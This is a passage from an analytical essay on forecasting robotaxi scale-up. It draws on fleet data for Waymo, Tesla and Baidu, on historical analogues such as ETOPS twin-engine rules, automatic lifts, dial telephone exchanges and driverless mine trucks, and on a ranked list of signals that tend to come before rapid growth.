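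The size of Tesla's unsupervised fleet is harder to establish, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Of Tesla's, 773 were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. By late November the register held 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had spotted only 518, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Waymo's 1,321 registrations may also exceed the number of cars it has in service, since Bloomberg's city figures from September show about 500.

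Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December, based on public data and riders' reports. The count includes cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, all of which still have drivers.

Mileage gives a rough check on the number of unsupervised Teslas. Waymo's cars average about 1,000 miles a week each. If Tesla's do the same, about 550 were running without supervision in mid-October. Tesla has added many Cybercabs since then, so a reasonable estimate for early December is between 550 and 1,300 unsupervised cars, up from a few dozen in spring. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but didn't say whether that included supervised driving.

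Tesla's robotaxi deployment closely follows state rules. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which place few restrictions on driverless cars. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari attributes the human drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars to California's rules. Tesla has no state permit there to test autonomous vehicles or carry passengers in them, and operates under the kind of licence a limousine company uses. Its Bay Area service is therefore an ordinary taxi service, unlike its driverless service elsewhere, and better software alone would not change that.

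### Baidu and Pony.ai

The other large robotaxi fleets are in China. According to the reader's comment quoted by CleanTechnica, Baidu (which runs Apollo Go) and Pony.ai each had over 1,000 driverless taxis in May 2026. Neither number is firm, but both companies were clearly beyond small trials.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, 80 to 100 of Baidu's cars stopped on main roads in Wuhan, including two ring roads. They had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, and a safety rule made each car stop where it was. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written a hundred days later, describes heavy congestion, several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency buttons didn't bring help, and traffic police had to rescue passengers. Police said there were no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on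 Baidu.

The reliability formulas in earlier sections assume that failures are independent, but in Wuhan a single fault stopped about a hundred cars at once. Stopping is sensible when one car has trouble on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a whole fleet does it on a ring road. Nobody could have foreseen this from a low failure rate per mile, and the harm from a shared fault grows with the size of the fleet. Forecasters should therefore ask which components all the cars depend on, as well as how often each car fails.

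Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. It had resumed in three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities also suspended robotaxi permits for several months, until July. The permit suspension presumably also delayed Pony.ai's expansion, although the fault was Baidu's. In California, by contrast, regulators suspended Cruise and let Waymo keep operating.

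The threshold then changed. A draft national standard, completed in June, requires a car that loses its connection to handle the situation safely without remote assistance. Baidu's managers also changed their goals, from accumulating test miles and permits to making a gross profit. In July the company began road tests in London with Uber and Lyft, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

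### The three dates for each operator

Waymo began growing rapidly about four years after it opened its Chandler service. Tesla took about six months, though it started from a very small base and operated in states with few requirements. Cruise never reached rapid growth. In the table, "by" means that the event happened no later than the date given.

| Operator | First working demonstration | First unsupervised operation | Start of rapid growth |
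|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 2010 | 2015 for a single ride; 2020 for a regular service | May 2024 |
| Cruise | By 2019, in California tests | By August 2023 | Never; it halted driverless service in late 2023 |
| Tesla | By 2022, as supervised FSD | January 2026 | Between July and October 2026 |
| Baidu and Pony.ai | By 2019 for Pony.ai, in California tests | By spring 2026 for both | By May 2026, if each had over 1,000 cars |

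## How earlier technologies crossed the threshold

The robotaxi industry is young and has too few companies to show how long it normally takes for rapid growth to begin, so a forecaster also needs older cases. Automatic lifts, automatic telephone exchanges and driverless mine trucks all replaced human operators. Twin-engine airliners replaced aircraft with three or four engines. A spare engine is a little like a safety driver, because it adds to the cost of every trip and matters only when something fails.

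### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine can fly on the other, but it has to land before that one fails too. In 1936 US rules required an airline flying a twin to show that it had a usable airfield at least every 100 miles along its route. From 1953 aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, and from 1964 the limit applied only to twins, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Twins crossing the Atlantic had to detour to stay near airports in Iceland or Greenland, as Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* explains.

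A new generation of much more reliable twin-engine planes entered service in the 1980s. In June 1985 the FAA published a procedure called ETOPS (then short for extended twin-engine operations), which let these planes fly farther from an airport if their engines rarely shut down in flight. The rates below come from the 2008 guide and are per 1,000 engine hours. An engine hour is one engine running for one hour.

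| Permitted distance from an airport | First allowed | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Engine hours per shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.03 | 33,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2000 for 207 minutes in the North Pacific (at the 180-minute rate); more widely by 2008 | 0.02 | 50,000 |

An airline that exceeds its rate must investigate, but the FAA does not withdraw approval solely because the rate is high. The original procedure also required experience before a twin-engine plane could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. The world fleet with the same airframe and engines needed 250,000 hours of service, and the airline needed a year of experience with that combination. Approval for 180 minutes required another year of flying under the 120-minute limit.

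The regulator's real concern was the loss of both engines, which is far too rare to measure directly. If each engine shuts down *E* times per hour, a flight lasts *T* hours and a diversion takes *D* hours, the chance of losing one engine and then the other before landing is about

2*ET* × *ED* = 2*E*²*TD*

At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an eight-hour flight with a two-hour diversion would have one double failure in 12.5 million flights. By the rule of three, airlines would have to make 37.5 million flights without a double failure to demonstrate that rate. But 250,000 engine hours would produce about 12 single shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of *E*. The FAA could therefore count single shutdowns, which are fairly common and mild, and use them to calculate the rate of catastrophic double failures.

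Because *E* is squared, halving the shutdown rate lets a twin-engine plane fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. The FAA's proposed rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), uses a similar model and concludes that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, independent engine failures no longer justify limiting the distance. Aviation Today (2003) reported that many of the world's 92 ETOPS airlines had already reached that rate, when the standard for flying up to 180 minutes from an airport was 0.02.

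The calculation doesn't hold if both engines fail for the same reason, as about a hundred of Baidu's cars did in Wuhan. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to fail. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing identical work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and to use separate mechanics or extra checks when they can't avoid it.

Growth in these flights began immediately. Trans World Airlines flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris in February 1985, a few months before the FAA published its general procedure. The 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft on the same route, and the airline spent $2.6 million per plane to meet the new standard. By about 1991, more than 20 airlines were flying Airbus twins under ETOPS, according to EncycloReader, which republishes Wikipedia articles. The number of airlines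 is only weak evidence of how fast the number of flights grew.

Approval also became quicker. Boeing asked the FAA to clear its 777 for 180 minutes from the day of delivery, based on design and testing instead of years in service. European regulators limited their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year. According to the FAA's 2008 guide, most approvals since the late 1980s had used an accelerated route of this kind. Once a regulator has seen one system succeed, it may require less operating experience from the next, so a forecaster who assumes that every newcomer must wait as long as the first company may predict too late a date.

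### Automatic lifts

In the familiar story about driverless lifts, the public was afraid of them. A radio report broadcast by WLRN (2015) describes the driverless lift of 1900 as "the Google car of its era", with passengers walking in, seeing no operator and walking out again. Then, in 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes.

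Fear was only part of the reason for the delay. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray in Elevator World, explains that the push-button lifts of the 1890s and 1900s suited private houses and small apartment buildings. They answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves, and the car stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. Busy office buildings still needed operators because these lifts could not do all of an operator's work.

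The lift maker Otis solved some of these problems in the 1920s. Automatic levelling let fast cars stop accurately, and in 1925 Otis applied for patents on a system that collected all the passengers going in one direction. It designed one version with an operator and one without. Only the version with an operator had power-operated doors, and Gray suggests that the doors of the time may not have been safe enough without someone watching them. As a stopgap, some busy buildings installed lifts that an operator ran at rush hour and passengers ran for the rest of the day, when lighter traffic made for what robotaxi developers would call an easier operating domain.

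Self-service lifts would save owners the cost of operators. In 1927 an Otis representative estimated that running two lifts around the clock took four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. But Otis did not claim to have made self-service practical in busy offices until it installed an electronically controlled system in Evanston, Illinois. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, that system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators.

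By then automatic lifts were good enough and cheap enough, but passengers' distrust held them back. In 1954 The New Yorker observed that most lifts going into New York's big new buildings were automatic, but owners would keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes how Westinghouse and Otis added recorded voices to ease the change. The voices told passengers to choose a floor, let go of the door or, in an emergency, stay calm. Emergency stop buttons and doors with safety bumpers made the lifts both safer and more reassuring.

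The evidence on strikes is mixed. A walkout that stops a city makes operators look more expensive, which raises *s* in the earlier cost formula and makes a less reliable machine acceptable. But nine years after the New York strike, owners there were still paying operators to ride in automatic lifts. In 1953 a Chicago union with 4,000 members campaigned against the new machines, according to a newspaper clipping on the website Pessimists Archive. Chicago already led the country in installing fully automatic lifts in office buildings, so the campaign may have been a response to their rapid spread. It came too late to explain the earlier delay.

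### Telephone exchanges

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. It replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records and census data to examine why the change took 90 years.

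AT&T tested automatic switching equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved the service. The company's managers also valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do more of the work, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Automatic switches did not match operators on speed and errors until around 1917. AT&T then recommended them for large cities, expecting to need 70–80% fewer operators, and the first such exchange opened two years later.

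Reliability therefore explains the wait before 1917 fairly well, but not the 61 years after it. The share of AT&T's network with dial service grew by about three percentage points a year in both the 1920s and the 1930s, reaching 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Most smaller cities changed over all at once, but the national share had no sudden jump.

One obstacle was that nearly everything else in the business depended on the operator. She timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped lost callers. Customers asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to print letters beside the digits on the dial. It also needed new handsets, directories, buildings and accounting methods, and had to teach the public to dial.

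Feigenbaum and Gross capture this in a model with one central task, such as switching calls, and several activities that depend on it. Automating a task saves *α*/2 in each activity it touches. Using the same method for both tasks, whether manual or automatic, saves a further *β*. The running cost of each activity is then

- 1 − *β* if everything is manual
- 1 − *α*/2 if only the switching is automatic
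- 1 − *α* − *β* if everything is automatic

If *β* is greater than *α*/2, automating the switching alone makes the company worse off, even if the machine does the job as well as the worker it replaces. For example, with *α* at 0.2 and *β* at 0.15, the cost rises from 0.85 to 0.90 when the company automates only the switching, but falls to 0.65 when it automates everything.

The other obstacle was market size. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and operators struggled with that complexity. Small towns didn't have this problem, so AT&T gained much less by automating there. The company waited for the equipment to improve or the town to grow, much as farmers below David's acreage threshold waited to buy a reaper.

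AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain the delay. In cities of up to 100,000 people, dial service cut the number of operators by nearly half. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed operators.

### Driverless mine trucks

Komatsu sold the first commercial system for driverless mine trucks in 2008 and has now put 1,000 trucks of its largest type into service, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. The Australian iron ore company Fortescue began using Caterpillar's system on a commercial scale in 2012, according to Caterpillar. Both deployments came well before Waymo's driverless service in Chandler.

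Pethe argues in *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up* that mines adopted driverless vehicles first because of their conditions, and that AI capability did not limit adoption. Haul roads in the Pilbara region of Western Australia are private, fenced and mapped to the centimetre. The mine operator is usually responsible for site safety, so there is little dispute about who pays for an accident. Mines also run day and night in remote places where drivers are scarce and expensive.

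Those conditions matter, but they shouldn't be contrasted so sharply with capability, because a fenced road with almost no pedestrians lets a much less capable system reach the threshold. Caterpillar reports no lost-time injuries attributable to its driverless trucks, which had driven nearly 200 million km when the company published its announcement *Milestone*. By the rule of three, that is compatible with up to one such injury every 67 million km. The figure would be remarkable on a city street, but in a mine it partly reflects how few people are near the trucks.

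Early growth was modest. In the same announcement, Caterpillar said its number of driverless trucks had risen by 40% in two years. More recent counts show a jump, almost all of it in one country. Mining Technology reports these figures from the research company GlobalData:

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 272% |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 591 | 718 | 21% |
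| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 84% |

China's fleet doubled about every six months, while the fleet outside China grew by only 15%, a rate that would double it in about five years. These counts can't show whether Chinese systems had only just become reliable enough or their makers had begun to produce them in volume.

GlobalData expected the number of driverless trucks worldwide to reach nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030, which already looks too low. In 2026 the Chinese supplier EACON said it had delivered more than 3,000, and the manufacturer Tonly signed an agreement for 800, according to Skillings. EACON's deliveries and Komatsu's 1,000 trucks add up to more than 4,000, although some delivered trucks may not be in use. GlobalData seems to have extrapolated from the slow growth of the older markets and missed the change in China.

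### What set the pace

| Case | Measure of reliability | Who set the threshold | Delay before growth | Pace afterwards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours | Regulators | At most five years after reliable twins arrived | One airline in early 1985, 92 by 2003 | Reliability and law |
| Automatic lifts | Level stops, safe doors and service in heavy traffic; no standard failure rate | Building owners, with an eye on tenants | About 50 years from push-button lifts to busy offices | Most lifts in New York's big new buildings by 1954 | Capability, then trust |
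| Telephone exchanges | Connection speed and errors | AT&T and its regional companies | 30 years from invention, two from matching operators | About three percentage points a year | Reliability, then cost and reorganisation |
| Mine trucks | Injuries, as reported by suppliers | Mine operators, under workplace safety law | About 16 years to the jump in China | 84% in the latest year | Reliability on closed roads, then probably cost and supply |

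Projecting failure rates alone would have worked well for twin-engine airliners, because the FAA had specified the required failure rate and airlines could fly the planes on longer routes with the same airports, crews and tickets. The same method would have predicted the date of the first dial exchange to within a few years but missed the end of the transition to dial by decades. It would have been little use for lifts, because owners cared about several kinds of performance and about how tenants felt.

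Robotaxis resemble airliners in that regulators control access and passengers already know how to use the service. Like telephone exchanges, they arrive city by city, and the operator must build depots and hire support staff in each one. A forecaster can reasonably use reliability to predict when the first regular service without a supervisor will begin, but should separately estimate the delay between that and rapid scaling.

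### How long technologies usually stay small

Four cases are a small, hand-picked reference class. Energy researchers have measured the same kind of wait more systematically. They call it the formative phase, the period when a technology is on sale but has not yet spread. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that companies often experimented for a long time with many small units before building larger ones.

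Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, compared 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones. They measured the time from when a company first sold the technology in a continuing series to when adoption reached 2.5% of the potential market. The average was 22 years and the median was 20.

| Technology | Formative phase, in years |
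|---|---|
| Oil refining by fluid catalytic cracking | 4 |
| Jet aircraft | 7 |
| Coal power | 9 |
| Nuclear power | 13 |
| Mobile phones | 14 |
| Washing machines; wind power | 15 each |
| Steamships | 19 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 20 |
| Steam locomotives; motorcycles | 21 each |
| Cars | 23 |
| Bicycles; natural gas power | 25 each |
| Electric bicycles | 35 |
| Stationary steam engines | 85 |

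Three quarters of these formative phases lasted between 9 and 25 years. Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that the phases have become shorter over time. Those of catalytic cracking, jets and nuclear power averaged eight years, which Bento and Wilson link to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions.

They also found that technologies that could directly replace an existing one took 17 years on average, compared with 31 for those that needed new infrastructure or habits. This seems to favour robotaxis, but the evidence is thin. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by judgement, tested the difference at only 80% confidence, and had five cases in one group and six in the other. Without the stationary steam engine, the slower group's average falls to about 20 years, which removes most of the difference.

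The measured length of a formative phase also depends on the start date and the market chosen. Danish wind power's formative phase lasted 15 years if it is counted from the start of continuing production in 1977, but the first commercial use was in 1891. Waymo passed 2.5% of California's ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, about five years after it opened in Chandler, but its share of all car journeys in the United States is still far below 2.5%.

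### The technologies that never crossed

Bento and Wilson sampled only technologies that eventually spread, and they call for research on those that did not. The four older cases have the same flaw. People retell the story of the lift because it succeeded and resembles the driverless car. Technologies that stayed small have fewer customers, leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so a reference class built from famous cases will make success look too likely.

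The breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, worked but still stalled. The earliest working example of nuclear power in Bento and Wilson's data is a breeder, EBR-I in Idaho, from 1951. Ordinary reactors reached 2.5% of their market in 1967, but breeders did not follow, and a US effort to commercialise them in the early 1980s failed. Bento and Wilson blame policies that pushed an immature technology onto the market. Cost is another likely reason, since extra fuel is worth little when uranium is cheap.

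A technology that stalls can still spread later. By 1950, wind power had worked for 60 years without spreading, and an observer might have counted it as a failure. In 2016, Bento and Wilson doubted whether carbon capture and storage had even begun its formative phase, because nobody had yet sold a continuing series of industrial-scale systems.

Leaving out technologies that never spread makes the estimated chance of growth too high. Of the 16 technologies, 13 were still in their formative phase after ten years, and four of those left it within the next five. That suggests a 31% chance that a technology still in this phase after a decade will leave it within five years. If there were also eight similar technologies that never spread, 21 would still be in the phase after ten years, and the chance would fall to 19%.

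Including failures makes a bigger difference the longer a technology has stayed small. After 25 years, electric bicycles and steam engines were the only technologies in the original sample that had not yet spread. Both eventually did, so the sample implies that any technology still small at that point is certain to spread. Adding the eight failures lowers that chance to one in five. The number eight is made up, because nobody has a complete list of failures.

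Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon later studied formative phases in *Time to get ready* (2018) using hazard models, which estimate the chance that a phase ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. These models can include technologies that are still in that phase, so they would reduce the bias if researchers recorded stalled technologies as carefully as successful ones.

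## Reading the signals that come before rapid growth

In the energy data, a technology that was still small after a decade had a 31% chance of spreading within five years, and a lower chance once failures are counted. A forecaster can start from a figure like that, then look for signals that a particular company will do better or worse than average.

A signal is useful if it is more common before success than before failure. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 30% chance of rapid growth, then sees a signal that appeared in 80% of companies that later succeeded and 40% of those that later failed. Of 100 such companies, 30 succeed, and 24 of those show the signal. The other 70 fail, and 28 of those show it. A company with the signal therefore has a 46% chance of success (24 in 52), while one without it has a 12.5% chance (6 in 48).

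The same calculation is quicker using odds. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 40%, or 2, so prior odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7. A signal equally common before success and failure has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

### Eight signals, ranked

Among the robotaxi companies discussed earlier, Waymo, Tesla, Baidu and Pony.ai grew rapidly, while Cruise, Uber and Apple closed their programmes. The ranking of signals below is a judgement based on these seven companies. Two signals are left unranked because there is too little evidence about them.

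| Rank | Signal | How to observe it | How long before growth | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid rides with no supervisor | Riders' reports and company filings | About four years for Waymo, six months for Tesla | Cruise, 2022 |
| 2 | Failure rate stays level as miles and operating domain grow | Crash reports divided by mileage | Up to 16 months for Waymo | Waymo on freeways, 2026 |
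| 3 | Permits without special conditions | Regulators' published decisions | Nine months for Waymo | Cruise, 2023 |
| 4 | Less time to open each new city | Permit and launch dates | None for Waymo, weeks at most for Tesla | Waymo, 2026 |
| 5 | Fewer staff per vehicle | Company disclosures | None; Waymo's figure came 21 months after growth began | San Francisco blackout, 2025 |
| 6 | Large equipment orders | Announcements, then deliveries | Six years for Waymo | 62,000 minivans, 2018 |
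| – | Operator accepts legal liability | Contracts and terms of service | Unknown | Cruise, which had no driver to blame |
| – | Insurers lower their prices | Premiums, if disclosed | Unknown | None known |

### Paid rides with no supervisor

A driverless fleet cannot grow until its operator removes the supervisors, so every company that succeeded must have done this. Their removal is an informative signal because most of the companies that failed never reached that stage. Payment helps distinguish a regular service from a one-off ride.

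Cruise is the exception. From September to November 2022 it gave 2,783 paid rides in driverless cars, four times as many as in the previous quarter, and reported one collision, according to a Verge report copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Eleven months later it halted its driverless service. The low collision count was weak evidence of safety because the cars had driven only 26,839 miles. One collision over that distance is a rate of 37 per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 208. That interval includes Waymo's California rate of 6.0 in the third quarter of 2026.

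Forecasters can also dismiss this signal too quickly. When Tesla removed its monitors across Austin in June 2026, *Waymo Already Won* (Wellborn, 2026) put the fleet at roughly twenty cars and said it was shrinking. Four months later, Tesla's unsupervised cars were driving 558,000 miles a week.

### Failure rates as the service expands

If a fleet's failure rate stays level while the fleet drives more miles in harder conditions, its earlier record probably did not depend on easy roads. Readers can check this for Waymo in California's filings. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 6.2 Waymo collisions per 100,000 rides in the third quarter of 2025 and 7.1 in the fourth. Hubbard's counts give 6.9 in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.9 in the third. These figures include any contact, however minor.

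None of the three companies that closed had a comparable record over tens of millions of driverless miles. However, Tesla began to grow after only a few hundred thousand unsupervised miles, so growth does not require this signal.

A steady collision rate can hide failures in which the car hits nothing. Waymo's rate was normal in the second quarter of 2026, despite the construction-zone failures that led to its freeway pause. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for passengers without a crash. An average across cities can also hide poor performance in one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the only city where IIHS found no improvement on human drivers, though the sample there was small.

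### Permits and new cities

A permit's conditions are more informative than its existence. In August 2026, Road to Autonomy reported that Nuro's California driverless testing permit limited its cars to 45 mph in two counties, and that WeRide's permit barred it from charging fares or carrying the general public. Waymo could charge for rides in 18 counties, on freeways and rural roads, day and night, and in rain and fog.

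Waymo won its first approval to charge for driverless rides in California nine months before its rapid growth began. Cruise won full approval at the same time but halted its driverless service about two months later. Cruise had been able to charge for some driverless rides since June 2022, six months before Waymo applied, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. That first permit covered only selected San Francisco streets at night. Tesla grew without any such permit in California because it could expand in Texas and Florida.

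The California Public Utilities Commission has not approved each new Waymo application faster than the last, though a forecaster might expect approvals to speed up as regulators gain confidence in a company. According to the dates in the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's four applications took 241, 42, 54 and 198 days. The last covered a much larger area and a new vehicle, and the commission's staff asked for more information on unaccompanied children and on passenger safety during major disruptions.

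Permits also affect how quickly a company can start service in a city. California's motor vehicle department approved Waymo's cars for San Diego on 21 November 2025. The utilities commission gave the final approval on 14 August 2026, and Waymo opened there on 1 September, the date Herger also gives for Tampa and Denver. That was 284 days after the department's approval but only 18 days after the commission's. A shorter gap in another state might therefore mean only that the state has fewer rules.

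City openings were also a late signal. Waymo grew rapidly in 2024 while serving only three metropolitan areas, and it didn't start opening several cities at a time until 2026, when its growth in California was slowing. Tesla expanded to three Florida cities in July 2026, at about the time its rapid growth began. The number of cars in each city is a better guide than the number of cities, since some of Waymo's newest markets had only dozens of cars.

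### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is the part of staffing most closely related to reliability, because staff help when the car cannot resolve a situation alone. Companies rarely disclose much about it. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that all seven US companies it asked refused to say how often their assistants step in.

Takeover counts from testing are no substitute. A former remote operator for Waymo reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while the company disclosed 21 disengagements for all of 2020, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The two figures may well count different events. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also does not require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, so the data stop when a company's commercial service begins.

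California's quarterly filings on robotaxi service cover remote assistance. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is about four per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate per mile as in the second quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter, so stops rose by about 18%, even though it gave 3% fewer rides. The cars needed help while driving empty as well as with passengers.

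These figures presumably use the state's definition of a stoppage event, a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, and so leave out shorter requests. Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. That can be true even if long stops have not become rarer. Two quarters are too few to show that progress has ended, but they do not support Waymo's expectation that the improvement would continue.

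Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does disclose how many assistants are on duty, about 70 at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* noted that the company had previously kept such numbers confidential. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. Because the law set that ratio, it is weak evidence of how often the cars need help.

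At 4 million miles a week, each hour of an assistant's time covers about 340 miles. If assistants earn $25 an hour, as in the earlier example, remote assistance costs about seven cents a mile, compared with $2.08 for a safety driver. Waymo can therefore expand even if its cars always need as much help as they do now. At the present ratio, its goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would require about 470 assistants on duty. Half of the current assistants work in the Philippines, so a falling wage bill could reflect cheaper labour rather than better software.

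The average ratio is less useful when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the state in a filing that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. It suspended the service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them caused by dark signals. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power.

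The ratio of assistants to vehicles also doesn't measure the quality of the help. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

### Liability and insurance

When a company sells a car that its owner must supervise, it can blame the owner for a crash. If the company later accepts legal liability for the car's driving, it risks its own money on the car's reliability. This could be a strong signal for privately owned cars. It adds little for robotaxis, because a company that removes the driver, as Cruise did, has nobody aboard to blame.

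Lower insurance prices would show that an outside insurer had judged the risk to be lower and staked money on that judgement. But operators do not usually publish their premiums, and the low claims in Swiss Re's studies don't show what any insurer charges. Having insurance is not a signal, because the California Public Utilities Commission applies its insurance rules to every company in its robotaxi programmes.

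### The 62,000 minivans

On 31 May 2018, Fiat Chrysler and Waymo announced that they had agreed to add up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivans to Waymo's fleet, with deliveries to begin late that year. According to Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018), Waymo had already received 600 of the minivans, and its system had driven 6 million miles in road tests. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who already believed that large-scale commercialisation was close, recalls in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025) that the news excited him.

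Waymo took fewer than 1,000 of the minivans, or less than 2% of the maximum. In early 2022 it had about 700 vehicles in total on the streets of California and Arizona, and many were not in active use. It retired the minivans from its Phoenix service in 2023 and replaced them with electric Jaguars, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*. Eight years after the announcement, it had fewer than 4,000 vehicles.

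The agreement was for "up to" 62,000 cars, so Waymo could buy fewer, and Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo disclosed neither the terms nor a completion date. At most, the agreement showed that Waymo's managers expected to need many cars. It was not evidence that the cars were reliable enough to run without supervisors.

A firm order with delivery dates and penalties would be better evidence, and vehicles carrying passengers would be better still. Zoox's federal exemption in July 2026 set another ceiling, allowing the company to deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year, but it doesn't show how many Zoox plans to deploy. The lack of an order can also mislead forecasters. Tesla builds its own robotaxis, so it didn't need to announce a large purchase before it began to grow.

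### Is scaling a separate test?

Even accurate signals from a small fleet may not predict how a large one will perform. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that getting the first hundred robotaxis working is 99% of the effort and expanding to a national fleet is "the other 99%". Waymo had about 1,000 cars when he wrote it.

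He expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into regular problems. With ten cars, a company can succeed by not hitting anything. With a hundred, it starts to meet wet concrete, towed vehicles and passengers getting out in unsafe places. With a thousand, it frequently meets situations that people can muddle through but software cannot. His example is a Waymo that could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire, so a police officer had to get in and move the car. Police might do that for one car, but not for a large fleet.

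If the failure rate per mile stays constant, ten times as many cars cause ten times as many incidents. If a city will tolerate only a fixed number of blocked fire engines a month, every tenfold increase in the fleet requires another nine of reliability. The required reliability therefore rises as the company grows, so a fleet that was reliable enough at 1,000 cars may not be at 10,000.

Koopman also argues that crash statistics leave out problems the companies cause for others, such as blocked streets and cars honking at each other in a car park at night. He says the industry will not reach scale unless it takes responsibility for these problems and earns more trust.

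Waymo's later results partly resolve this. By June 2026 it had nearly 4,000 cars, and it reported 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers across 271 million miles, compared with 90% fewer across its first 127 million. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) adds that crashes with pedestrians were down 93% and those with cyclists 86%. So growth did not bring many serious crashes of new kinds. Waymo also grew fourfold despite the disruption Koopman describes, which suggests he overstated how much trust it needed.

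The results do not address Koopman's point about other failures. He had listed flooded roads and stopped school buses as existing problems, and Waymo later recalled its software over flooding. Its stops for remote assistance grew as fast as its mileage, and Hubbard reports that complaints rose in the same quarter that collisions fell. One reader replied to Koopman that human drivers also cause plenty of disruption that nobody counts. The objection is fair, but without those counts there is no human benchmark for these failures. Waymo's fleet of 4,000 cars is also still less than ten times the size of the one Koopman was writing about.

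### Combining several signals

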